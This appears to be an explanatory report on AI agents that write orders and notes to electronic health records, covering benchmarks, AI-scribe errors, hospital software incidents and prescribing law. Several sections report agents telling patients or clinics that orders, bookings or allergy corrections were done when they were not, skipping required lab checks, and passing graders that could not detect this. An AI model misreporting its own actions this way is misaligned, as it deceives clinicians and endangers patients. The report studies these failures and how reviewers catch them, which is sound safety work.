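Across 14 models in the English sessions, agents earned an average of 82.6% of the available marks for looking up a single fact, 76.1% for writing to the record, 54.9% for clinical reasoning and 47.5% for gathering information from several sources. They were therefore better at writing than at much of the work that should come before it, and an agent can fill in a potassium order correctly but miss the kidney result that makes the order dangerous.

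Scores for writing orders varied widely with how the doctor phrased the request. Agents scored about 90% when the doctor used a pronoun or a phrase like "given all this" to refer back to something, but 55.6% when the doctor left out the verb. For example, "And the potassium?" could mean check the level or order a dose. The missing verb may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different requests. When the researchers restored the missing words across all types of task, the scores of the eight models they retested rose by only 2.2 points on average. Even so, an agent should ask what the doctor meant by an ambiguous request before it writes to a record.

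Agents rarely did well on every request in a session. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, earned at least 60% of the marks on all four requests in 23.5% of the English sessions, and at least 75% on all four in 8.0%.

Du and colleagues used a language model to grade each answer against the record and a list of criteria. Its grades matched those of trained human graders on about 95% of a sample of criteria. The model was given the agent's answer but not the requests the agent had made, so an agent that falsely reported placing an order might still have earned marks for it.

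### Orders that only appear to go through

MedAgentBench has a related flaw. When an agent sends an order, the software checks only that it can parse the text, then reports success without passing the order to the record. Jiang and colleagues disclose this and explain that carrying out the orders would have meant resetting the server between tasks, and the server takes about 90 seconds to start.

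Bellibatlu and colleagues tested some of these orders on a real server. They sent the same order to two addresses that agents had used. The server created the order at one address but returned an error and created nothing at the other. MedAgentBench would have reported success to the agent both times.

This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores in their own experiments, since none of the 251 successful runs used an address that the server would have refused. The bigger problem is that the test can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. On a ward, an agent might correct the address and try again, place the order twice, or report that the order is done. Chen's second version of the test uses the same environment, so its 91% result doesn't measure how agents respond to refusals either.

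### The same task, five times

Language models can give different answers on the same chart because their software usually picks each word partly at random. Running each task only once can't show how much the answers vary.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 MedAgentBench tasks. Each model ran every task five times under the same conditions at both a low and a higher randomness setting, for a total of 1,000 runs. The researchers compared the scores and the orders, which here include recorded measurements. The comparison covers what they call "ordering groups", which are sets of five repeated runs in which the agent placed at least one order.

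| Number of ordering groups | Qwen, low randomness | Qwen, higher | Llama, low | Llama, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in some way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| The code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In the worst case, Llama's orders differed in all 43 groups. Some differences were technical, such as sending the order to the wrong address, but others would matter to a patient. In 28 groups, Llama recorded a different code, value, drug or dose from one run to the next, although the dose changed in only three of them.

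The count of 43 out of 43 is also partly due to running each task five times, since every extra run is another chance to find a difference. The researchers therefore also calculated how often two runs of the same task differed, which was 78% of the time for Llama at the higher setting and 8% for Qwen at the lower one.

In 22 of Llama's 43 groups, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing mark even though the orders differed. A hospital that saw only the marks would think the agent was repeating one mistake, when it was making several.

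These rates do not carry over to leading models. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, were compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and passed only 18–31% of runs. The test used the original version of MedAgentBench, in which agents write their own web requests, and many of the differences came from errors in those requests. When an agent passed a task all five times, it ordered the same thing each time. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but it does not show that strong agents' orders vary when they succeed.

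There is some evidence that stronger models also vary between attempts. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed about 57% of tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 28% in all three, so it had mixed results on roughly three tasks in ten. These figures are for whole tasks, so some of the variation may come from the notes rather than the orders.

Hospitals could set the models' randomness to zero, but this may not be enough. At that setting, Bellibatlu's models gave identical answers when they handled one request at a time, but the wording sometimes changed when the same computer was busy with other requests. It is safer to run each test task several times and count the orders that change. In three of Qwen's groups, the agent placed a referral in only four of five runs, so a single test would have missed the problem four times out of five.

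### The mistakes agents make

These tests give little evidence of how often agents write orders for the wrong patient or order tenfold doses, which are among the most frightening errors. Ghafouri added both errors to correct runs to test whether AI reviewers would notice them. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Eyal Klang and others in which clinical agents acted without noticing errors in a patient's identity.

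Agents do skip laboratory checks even when researchers have not planted the error. Ghafouri had two open models attempt an expanded set of 315 MedAgentBench tasks, for 1,260 runs in all, and checked every step against a set of rules. A quarter of the runs broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and reports of actions the agent never submitted.

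Most of those runs had failed the benchmark anyway. But in nine of the 587 that passed, the agent correctly ordered nothing even though it had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this decision. An agent that skips this step would also leave a patient with low potassium untreated.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that talk to patients, book appointments and request refills. The researchers work for Amazon, which sells such agents. Ten models each held 1,200 conversations with simulated patients, and two language models marked the results. The weaker agents often acted before the patient had confirmed.

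Stronger agents made subtler mistakes. For example, some Claude models told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the booking tool had returned July 3. The weakest model earned at least an adequate mark for handling such tasks correctly in 58% of conversations, and the strongest did so in 98%. The two models that did the marking, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also finished first and second overall. They may have favoured their own style, although clinicians who marked a sample were usually within one point of them on a five-point scale.

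Every model was worse at recognising when to ask a medical question before carrying out a routine request. The strongest model did this adequately in 88% of conversations and the weakest in 32%. Agents often processed a refill or a change of pharmacy without asking about symptoms, even for patients on several drugs.

**Models sometimes report actions they never took.** The weakest model in that study, Qwen3-Next-80B, often told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had done neither. The leading models rarely did this, but a test of newer models found that they may still do so after a system refuses their request.

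*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents worked in simulated business software instead of a health record, but five of the 41 tasks involved clinics' support tickets with patient data. In one, a user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The software rejected the change and returned a message that nothing had been changed. In 10 of 57 runs, the agent told the clinic that the record had been updated.

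This kind of error is hard to find because it leaves no wrong entry, and the clinic would have no reason to check whether the allergy was in the record. A fairly simple remedy is to have software outside the agent, which can reread the record after each write and report what it finds, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made no such errors on the patient-record tickets, but each had only 15 runs, so the true error rate could still be close to one in five. Both did much worse on other work, such as questions about customer accounts that contained confidential data or misleading documents. GPT-6 Astra broke the rules in 12 of 36 such runs.

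Some of these tasks included false information in places where staff often write. In one, the official record listed a support ticket as solved, but chat messages said someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models treated the messages as correct, in 47 of 57 runs. An agent using health records might similarly rely on an old message about a patient's dose instead of the current medication list. Hospitals should therefore tell agents which part of the record takes priority, and test them on charts with contradictory entries.

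### Can AI reviewers catch a wrong order?

Doctors miss many errors when they review AI suggestions, so a hospital might have a second model check an agent's orders first. Ghafouri tested this in November 2026. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. Six open models then reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately, without being told which were faulty.

The reviewers' results depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Many errors don't change the answer. For example, an agent that orders 300 mEq of potassium instead of 30 can still report the correct potassium level.

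Showing reviewers the agent's requests helped, but they still flagged around 40% of correct runs. When they also saw the data that the record returned, false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at noticing misreported laboratory values. The physicians in Chanda's study had a similar problem with wrong answers that seemed to have a supporting source. Reviewers should see the laboratory result itself, but perhaps not the agent's explanation of it.

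Ghafouri compared the reviewers with MedAgentBench's own grading program, which has the answer key, and with a rule-based program that has no answer key but can read the full record. The rule-based program checks, for example, that the agent looked up a potassium level before ordering potassium.

| Error added | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
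| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False report of completion | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All 416 errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

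The grader scored only the answer and the order, so it passed all 38 runs in which an agent skipped the laboratory check. An agent could therefore get full marks on these tasks by guessing that the patient's potassium was low.

The rule-based checker and the majority of AI reviewers together caught 97% of the errors, because they missed different things. The reviewers caught every wrong code, which the checker had no rule for, and the checker caught every missing step, including those the reviewers overlooked. The table shows that for every type of error except misreported values, one method or the other caught every case. The errors that escaped both, about a dozen, were therefore all misreported values, and they made up roughly one in five errors of that type.

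Adding more AI reviewers helped much less, because they tended to miss the same errors. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, a model trained on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size caught all nine. In a sample of verdicts that wrongly passed a run, some noted that a value contradicted the record.

The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would achieve. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the checker's rules, and each faulty run had only one clear error. Scripts, not agents, had produced 32 of the 34 correct medication orders she started from, so the reviewers saw unusually tidy examples. She also chose only correct runs that the checker had already passed, so the study doesn't measure how often the checker would block a good order.

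False alarms remain a problem when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best reviewer's warnings would point to real errors. For 1,000 orders with 10 errors, that reviewer would produce about 34 warnings, 8 or 9 of them real. A pharmacist could still read each one properly.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each complete 95 of 100 potassium tasks correctly. The first fails the other five by stopping to ask a doctor for help, and the second fails them by ordering 300 mEq instead of 30. Hospitals should not give these agents the same permissions, even though their pass rates are equal.

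The published scores combine very different kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues mark a task as failed whether the agent omits one part of a monitoring plan or recommends a drug that could harm the patient. Jiang and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the agent writes a full sentence instead of a number. Ghafouri graded each planted error by the harm it could cause, from none to death, but used fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. Anyone running these tests could also grade agents' real failures by the harm they could cause.

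A low violation rate can also be misleading. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest rates in the October test, with violations in 23% of its runs, but it did the task correctly in only 25%, the lowest share of any model. In about half its runs, it committed no violation but failed to do the task. On a ward, an agent like this could leave patients waiting for drugs that nobody had ordered.

The tests are also too small to rule out rare, serious errors. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 order in 1,000 contains a tenfold overdose, a hospital would need about 3,000 test orders without one. Liu's test has only 26 tasks about prescribing. Hospitals could get closer to 3,000 by generating variations on the same order, with different potassium levels, kidney results and existing prescriptions.

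Neither Liu's test nor MedAgentBench gives the agent a tool for cancelling an order or correcting an existing entry, so a high score on either is no reason to let an agent do these things.

How much protection a permission offers also depends on how the agent typically fails. Limiting an agent to drafts, for example, would not prevent GPT-5.5's most common failure with orders, which was to mention an order in the note but never create it. The doctor would have no order to review, and might assume from the note that one was already in place. Hospitals can guard against this with software that compares each note with the orders in the record and alerts the doctor to any that are missing.

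## Which clinical actions cannot be undone, and what harm have automated systems done?

A doctor can cancel a wrong order in seconds, but this does not help a patient who has already taken the drug. An action is irreversible if its effect on the patient remains after staff correct the record. Most kinds of changes to the record start out reversible and later become irreversible, often without anyone noticing. In several well-known cases of harm from hospital software, staff could have corrected the record easily but learned of the error too late.

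### When a write becomes irreversible

| Write | Correcting the record is enough until | What staff can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drug order | The patient gets the first dose | Monitor the patient and treat any harm |
| Wrongly cancelled or missing order | The time when the patient needed the treatment | Give the treatment late, if it can still help |
| Message to a patient | The software sends it | Send a correction |
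| Prescription | The pharmacy receives it | Cancel it at the pharmacy, or contact a patient who has already collected the drug |
| Diagnosis or allergy entry | Someone acts on it, or another system copies it | Correct the copies and review any decisions based on them |

The time staff have to catch a mistake can vary greatly within one row. If an agent orders 30 mEq of oral potassium at 2 a.m. for the 8 a.m. drug round, staff have six hours. If it orders an infusion to start immediately, they may have only minutes.

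The deadline for a missed treatment is the hardest to see. The chart records the time when a nurse gives a dose, but it has no entry when nobody orders one, and the patient may seem only slightly worse the next day. Blocking an order can also cause a missed treatment, as in the Philadelphia warfarin trial, where a critically ill patient never got a preventive antibiotic.

Doctors can sometimes treat the harm from an action that cannot be undone. For example, they can lower a dangerously high potassium level if they detect it in time, but the treatment has its own risks.

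### Stopping a drug in the chart may not stop the pharmacy

When a doctor in a US clinic stops a drug, the patient's chart changes at once, but the pharmacy usually keeps its own list in separate software. Unless the pharmacy learns of the change, it can keep refilling the prescription. **CancelRx** is an electronic message to the pharmacy's software that uses the original prescription's order number to find the right entry and block it.

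UW Health, an academic health system in Wisconsin, introduced CancelRx in October 2017. *CancelRx* (Chui, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the year before with the year after, including only cases in which the prescriber wanted the pharmacy to know about the change. The pharmacy's software showed the cancellation within three days in about 34% of these cases before CancelRx and in 93% afterwards.

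The old process depended on medical assistants to phone or fax the pharmacy. The record software put these tasks in a special inbox folder that some assistants did not know existed.

*Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023) came closer to measuring harm by counting how often pharmacies sold drugs after prescribers had stopped them. Before CancelRx, patients bought 2,162 of 27,171 stopped drugs (8.0%) within six months. After CancelRx, they bought 369 of 26,127 (1.4%), about 1,700 fewer than at the old rate. The rate fell immediately and stayed low, so CancelRx is the most likely explanation. The study did not count injuries.

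Some cancellations still fail. About 14% of the stopped prescriptions in that study did not produce a CancelRx message. Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues (*CancelRx implementation*, 2022) watched pharmacists at UW Health's pharmacies handle 48 messages, four of which the software could not match to a prescription. Pharmacists said this happened when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old. A pharmacy that can't find a match can send a refusal back to the prescriber. If an agent stopped the drug, that refusal might go to a doctor who never knew about the change.

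CancelRx can also stop a drug the patient needs. *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) found that CancelRx caused some unintended cancellations. One pharmacist told Watterson's team that she checked the chart every time, because the doctor might only be removing an old entry before renewing the prescription. The messages gave no reason. By the time pharmacists read them, the software had already blocked the drug, and Chui's interviewees found there was no "undoing" it.

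At UW Health, the record sends the pharmacy a CancelRx message by default when a prescriber stops an electronic prescription, according to *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*. An agent with similar permissions that tidies medication lists could remove what looks like a duplicate entry and block the patient's only remaining refill. The pharmacist might not notice. Pharmacists at UW Health went from receiving 3–5 cancellation messages a week to 20–50, and they left more than half of the CancelRx messages that Watterson's team observed uninvestigated.

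### Correcting an entry and finding the copies

Clinicians usually correct a signed note by writing an addendum, a dated addition that appears with the original, rather than by deleting the mistake. If a note is in the wrong patient's chart, they can mark it "entered in error", which keeps the note but warns people and software not to rely on it. Keeping the original lets investigators see what earlier readers saw, but an agent can also still find the false statement. An agent that searches old notes should therefore retrieve each note's status and any addenda along with its text.

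Correcting an entry in a health record does not correct the copies already made of it. *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case published by the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a woman who took digoxin, a heart drug that is dangerous in large doses. Her home medication list gave the dose as 0.0625 with no unit, and staff did not check it. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose was ten times too high. A resident there correctly converted the wrong figure into 625 micrograms. The pharmacist overrode a warning about the maximum dose without calling the doctor. The nurse recorded giving the drug, and the patient died.

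The resident's arithmetic was right, so checking the conversion would not have caught the mistake. Once the second facility had its own order, correcting the first facility's list would not have changed that order, and someone would have had to phone the second facility.

Errors also spread within a chart. Doctors often start today's note by copying yesterday's, which is called copying forward. Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age*, warns that this can repeat information that was already wrong. Salber also describes a doctor who countersigned a resident's note using a template that said he had examined the patient, although she had gone to surgery before he could.

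If ten notes contain the same false diagnosis, a reader may take them for ten observations when nine are copies. A language model could make the same mistake and repeat the diagnosis in a new note. Software could help by recording where each copied passage came from, so that staff who correct one copy can find the rest.

Sometimes a correction doesn't last. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, told Congress that updates to a patient's medication list in the department's new record system often did not appear at the next appointment (VA OIG, 2024). An agent that corrected a list there would have needed to check it again later.

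### Errors in notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) counts the errors in 565 notes that three commercial products produced from 142 consultations. These were 57 British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote.

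An AI model read every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 confirmed findings, many of them duplicates. Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one.

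The largest group, with 111 findings, involved allergies and medication. The table shows some of these errors and two others that could affect later orders.

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
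| An inaudible answer about allergies from a patient with chest pain | A definite aspirin allergy |
| A heart tracing still to be arranged | A heart tracing done that day |
| A choice between two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both |

The invented aspirin allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The danger from the heart tracing is less obvious, but a doctor or agent who believes the tracing has been done has no reason to order it.

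The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review some of the possible errors again with more lenient instructions, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Clinicians who checked the confirmed findings agreed with 20 of 21 in one sample and all 12 in another, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have agreed too readily.

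The products also had no access to a patient's chart, which would normally supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. No clinician had corrected the drafts, and the consultations put no real patients at risk. The drafts therefore show which errors clinicians have to catch, but not how many they miss or whom those errors harm.

### A false diagnosis in an English patient's record

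In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London got a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the false diagnosis to a summary in his primary care record. Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had generated the summary.

The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary instead described chest pain and probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

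An NHS representative told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the errors and started correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The representative called it a "one-off case of human error". The screening invitation probably resulted from the false diagnosis, though Nolan could not confirm this.

The reviewer noticed that the summary was wrong but mistakenly saved it without the corrections. Software could have prevented this by refusing to file a draft while someone had unsaved corrections open. The tool was also partly at fault, because the reviewer could not have saved a wrong summary if it had produced a correct one.

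The false entry was discovered by chance, because the man had a routine blood test booked for the day after he opened the letter and the nurse asked about the diabetes. A patient who already had diabetes, or who was too ill to question the letter, might not have noticed other errors in the same summary. The man seems to have suffered no physical harm, but a doctor who believed the record could have treated him for two diseases he did not have.

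### How a boy at UCSF got 38½ tablets

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He was due one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly, but received 38½.

The pharmacist asked a resident to change her order to 160 mg, or one tablet. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but Salber explains that the software had kept the unit from the previous entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed about 38.5 kg.

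160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The software had dose alerts, but clinicians at the hospital often overrode alerts (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, 2015). The hospital had also decided against limits that would block doses far above the published maximum. The pharmacist approved the order, and a robot packed the tablets. Nobody at the pharmacy checked its work, because the hospital had bought the robot partly for its accuracy.

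The nurse had doubts. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the first tablet's bar code, and the screen confirmed the dose. The boy may also have had doubts, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that staff discovered the error only when the patient complained of anxiety and tingling and said he felt "numb all over". He had a major seizure but recovered.

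Each check after the order had less information than the one before. The resident and pharmacist knew the intended dose, but the robot and the bar-code scanner could only compare tablets with an order that was already wrong. The scan then made things worse by giving the nurse a reason to dismiss her suspicion.

An agent could cause the same error by sending a number without a unit and leaving the software to fill one in. The software should reject any order without a unit. It should also show the signer the dose in tablets, since "38.5 tablets" looks much stranger than "160". A firm maximum dose might also have helped.

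### The VA orders that reached nobody

The VA introduced a new record system from Cerner, now part of Oracle, at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. By the following June, the software had sent more than 11,000 orders to what staff later called the "unknown queue" instead of delivering them, as VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022) explains.

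When doctors placed an order, they picked a location from a menu. For some orders, the menu included locations that the software could not match to a real destination. The doctor could still sign the order, and it looked complete, but it went to a queue that staff did not know about, and nobody got a warning. Four days after the system started, a staff member reported lost orders, which led to the discovery of the queue.

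VA reviewers identified 149 adverse events.

| Level of harm | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line, and needed psychiatric hospital care |
| Moderate | 52 | A patient did not get compression stockings and needed urgent care for worsening leg swelling |
| Minor | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment |

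The VA defined "minor" as no injury and no extra care, so only 54 of the 149 events met its threshold for more serious harm. But damage from uncontrolled diabetes can take years to appear, so a review soon after the event could easily miss it.

About 8,500 of the 11,000 orders were for radiology, according to Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022). The VA's deputy secretary argued that these orders were filled, but the inspectors kept them in the count because staff still had to deal with each one.

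The deputy secretary also blamed human error for most unfilled orders, but the inspectors' explanation is more convincing. The VA's previous software prevented doctors from signing an invalid order, whereas the new system accepted the order without warning them.

To clear the queue, staff had to read each patient's chart to decide how urgent the order was, then cancel it and enter it again. Oracle Cerner added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but orders kept ending up in the queue. At a meeting that June, an official reported an average of 28 orders in the queue, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning. Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that the VA has since addressed the problem, and that a scheduling error in the same system contributed to a patient's death.

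Later safeguards cannot catch an undelivered order, because the pharmacist and nurse never see it. The agent that placed it would probably report success, just as agents in MedAgentBench got a success message for orders that the server never received. The only reliable check is to look for the next step, such as a booked appointment or a blood sample, and alert someone if it has not happened by a set date.

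### Letters to living patients, and two radiation errors

On 20 October 2025, MaineHealth, a large health system in the northeastern US, sent 531 living patients letters that offered condolences on their deaths and told their relatives how to settle their estates. A spokesperson blamed an error in the software that generates estate letters and said the patients' charts had never listed them as dead, according to ABC News' *Maine health system accidentally sends letters to more than 500 patients* (2025).

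The charts needed no correction, and correcting them would not have helped someone who had just opened the letter. The software could easily have prevented the error by checking each chart for a recorded death before sending a letter. A daily limit on letters would also have helped, since 531 is an unusually large number of deaths to process at once.

Because of software errors, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the manufacturer had removed physical safety devices used in earlier machines and relied on software instead. If an operator quickly corrected a typing mistake, the machine could fire a powerful beam with the wrong settings. Operators saw only a cryptic error message and could press a key to continue.

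At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, staff misunderstood a CT scanner's default setting, and 206 patients got about eight times the expected radiation. Nobody noticed until a stroke patient told the hospital that he was losing his hair, according to Scientific American's *Hospital error leads to CT scan radiation overdoses in 206 patients*. The scanner repeated the same dose for every patient, whereas a careless doctor might have harmed only a few before someone intervened.

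### Has an AI agent's own write harmed a patient?

None of these incidents involved an AI agent that changed a record or placed an order by itself. The English case comes closest, since a language model invented the diagnoses, but a person saved them to the record. The others involved ordinary software, and usually a human mistake that the software passed along or hid. These cases can't show how often agents would harm patients, or even how often the older software did, because they are individual incidents with no count of the orders that went well. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Robert Wachter, the UCSF doctor who made the 2013 overdose the centre of a book, still said that patients are "far safer with computers than without them".

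The causes of these accidents apply to agents more than the rates do. An agent can omit a unit, trust a false success message or copy an old error as easily as a person can. An agent might also prevent some of these accidents. In Ghafouri's test, a majority vote of AI reviewers caught every tenfold dose error, so a similar check might well have flagged the dose of 38½ tablets.

None of these cases involved an agent, but that is only weak reassurance. Clinicians still sign agents' drug orders, so agents have had few chances to cause this kind of harm alone. Even if an agent did cause such harm, the hospital might never attribute it to the agent, especially if the agent used a doctor's login. If a doctor signed the agent's draft, an incident report would probably describe a prescribing error, much as the NHS described the false diabetes diagnosis as human error.

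Voluntary reports also miss most errors, as Adelman's study found for wrong-patient orders. Harm from an order that an agent failed to place would be even less likely to be reported, because there would be no entry to investigate.

Hospitals could search for harm from agents instead of waiting for reports. They could list every entry an agent wrote or prepared that someone later cancelled, corrected or marked as entered in error, then read the charts to find out what happened to the patients before the change. To find omissions, they would also need to review patients for whom the agent did nothing, such as those with low potassium who never got an order.

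## May software order treatment without a clinician's approval, and what have trials shown?

In the United States, software generally cannot prescribe drugs on its own. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and software that treats patients without a clinician's review usually also needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Utah has relaxed some state rules so that companies can test AI prescribing, but in its best-known pilot, doctors were still approving every prescription in August 2026. The best evidence that software can safely treat patients by itself comes from insulin pumps, which do a much narrower task than an AI agent.

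### Why a prescription needs a licensed person

Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed to administer it has prescribed it. Each state decides which professions qualify. An AI agent has no licence, so a licensed practitioner must authorize its orders. The practitioner can do this by signing the order or by approving a protocol in advance, as with standing orders for nurses.

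States can relax their own licensing rules but cannot waive the federal requirement. H.R. 238, a bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner under federal law. The system would need authorisation from both the state and the FDA, so a hospital could not decide on its own to let its agent prescribe.

Some states are moving faster than Congress. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI and attributes resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears.

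### When software needs the FDA's permission

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or treatment guidelines.
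3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An agent that reads a potassium level of 3.2, recommends 30 mEq and shows the doctor the result and the dosing rule could meet all four conditions. If the agent makes the same calculation but has write permission and activates the order itself, no professional can review its reasoning before the order takes effect, so the exemption does not apply and the agent can become a regulated device.

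The exemption requires that a doctor be able to review the reasoning, but not that the doctor actually does so. An agent could therefore qualify even if doctors sign nearly everything it proposes. In Chanda's experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a wrong one seemed to have a supporting source.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. Its previous guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a medical device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to sell an agent that prepares a single potassium order, with its reasons, for a clinician to sign, but not an agent that signs the order itself.

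In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments on the technology's "unique risks" and potential benefits (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). One concern in the paper is that a conversation may begin with information and end with instructions (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*). For example, a patient might ask a chatbot what a high potassium result means and be told to stop a heart drug. The discussion paper creates no new rules, and comments closed on 19 October. Earlier in August, the American Medical Association had called for FDA oversight based on a product's risk.

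It is also uncertain how strictly the FDA will enforce its existing rules. In July, a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone described its approach as hands-off.

**Europe.** The UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professions that may prescribe, including doctors, dentists, and some nurses and pharmacists. EU law likewise defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. EU device rules require an outside assessment before sale for most software that informs treatment decisions, and are stricter where an error could cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act, which is still being phased in, also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk medical AI. Oversight need not mean approving each order, but the prescribing rules still put an agent in much the same position as in the US.

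### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a state regulator to temporarily relax a rule for one company. In October 2025, it made such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The pilot launched in January 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind.

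Doctronic's AI may renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. These signed terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

The original list included about 190 drugs, among them treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out injectables and short-term antibiotics, according to HLTH (2026), but included blood thinners such as apixaban. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

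A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer dose or schedule.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. The AI recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

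Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The fee is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

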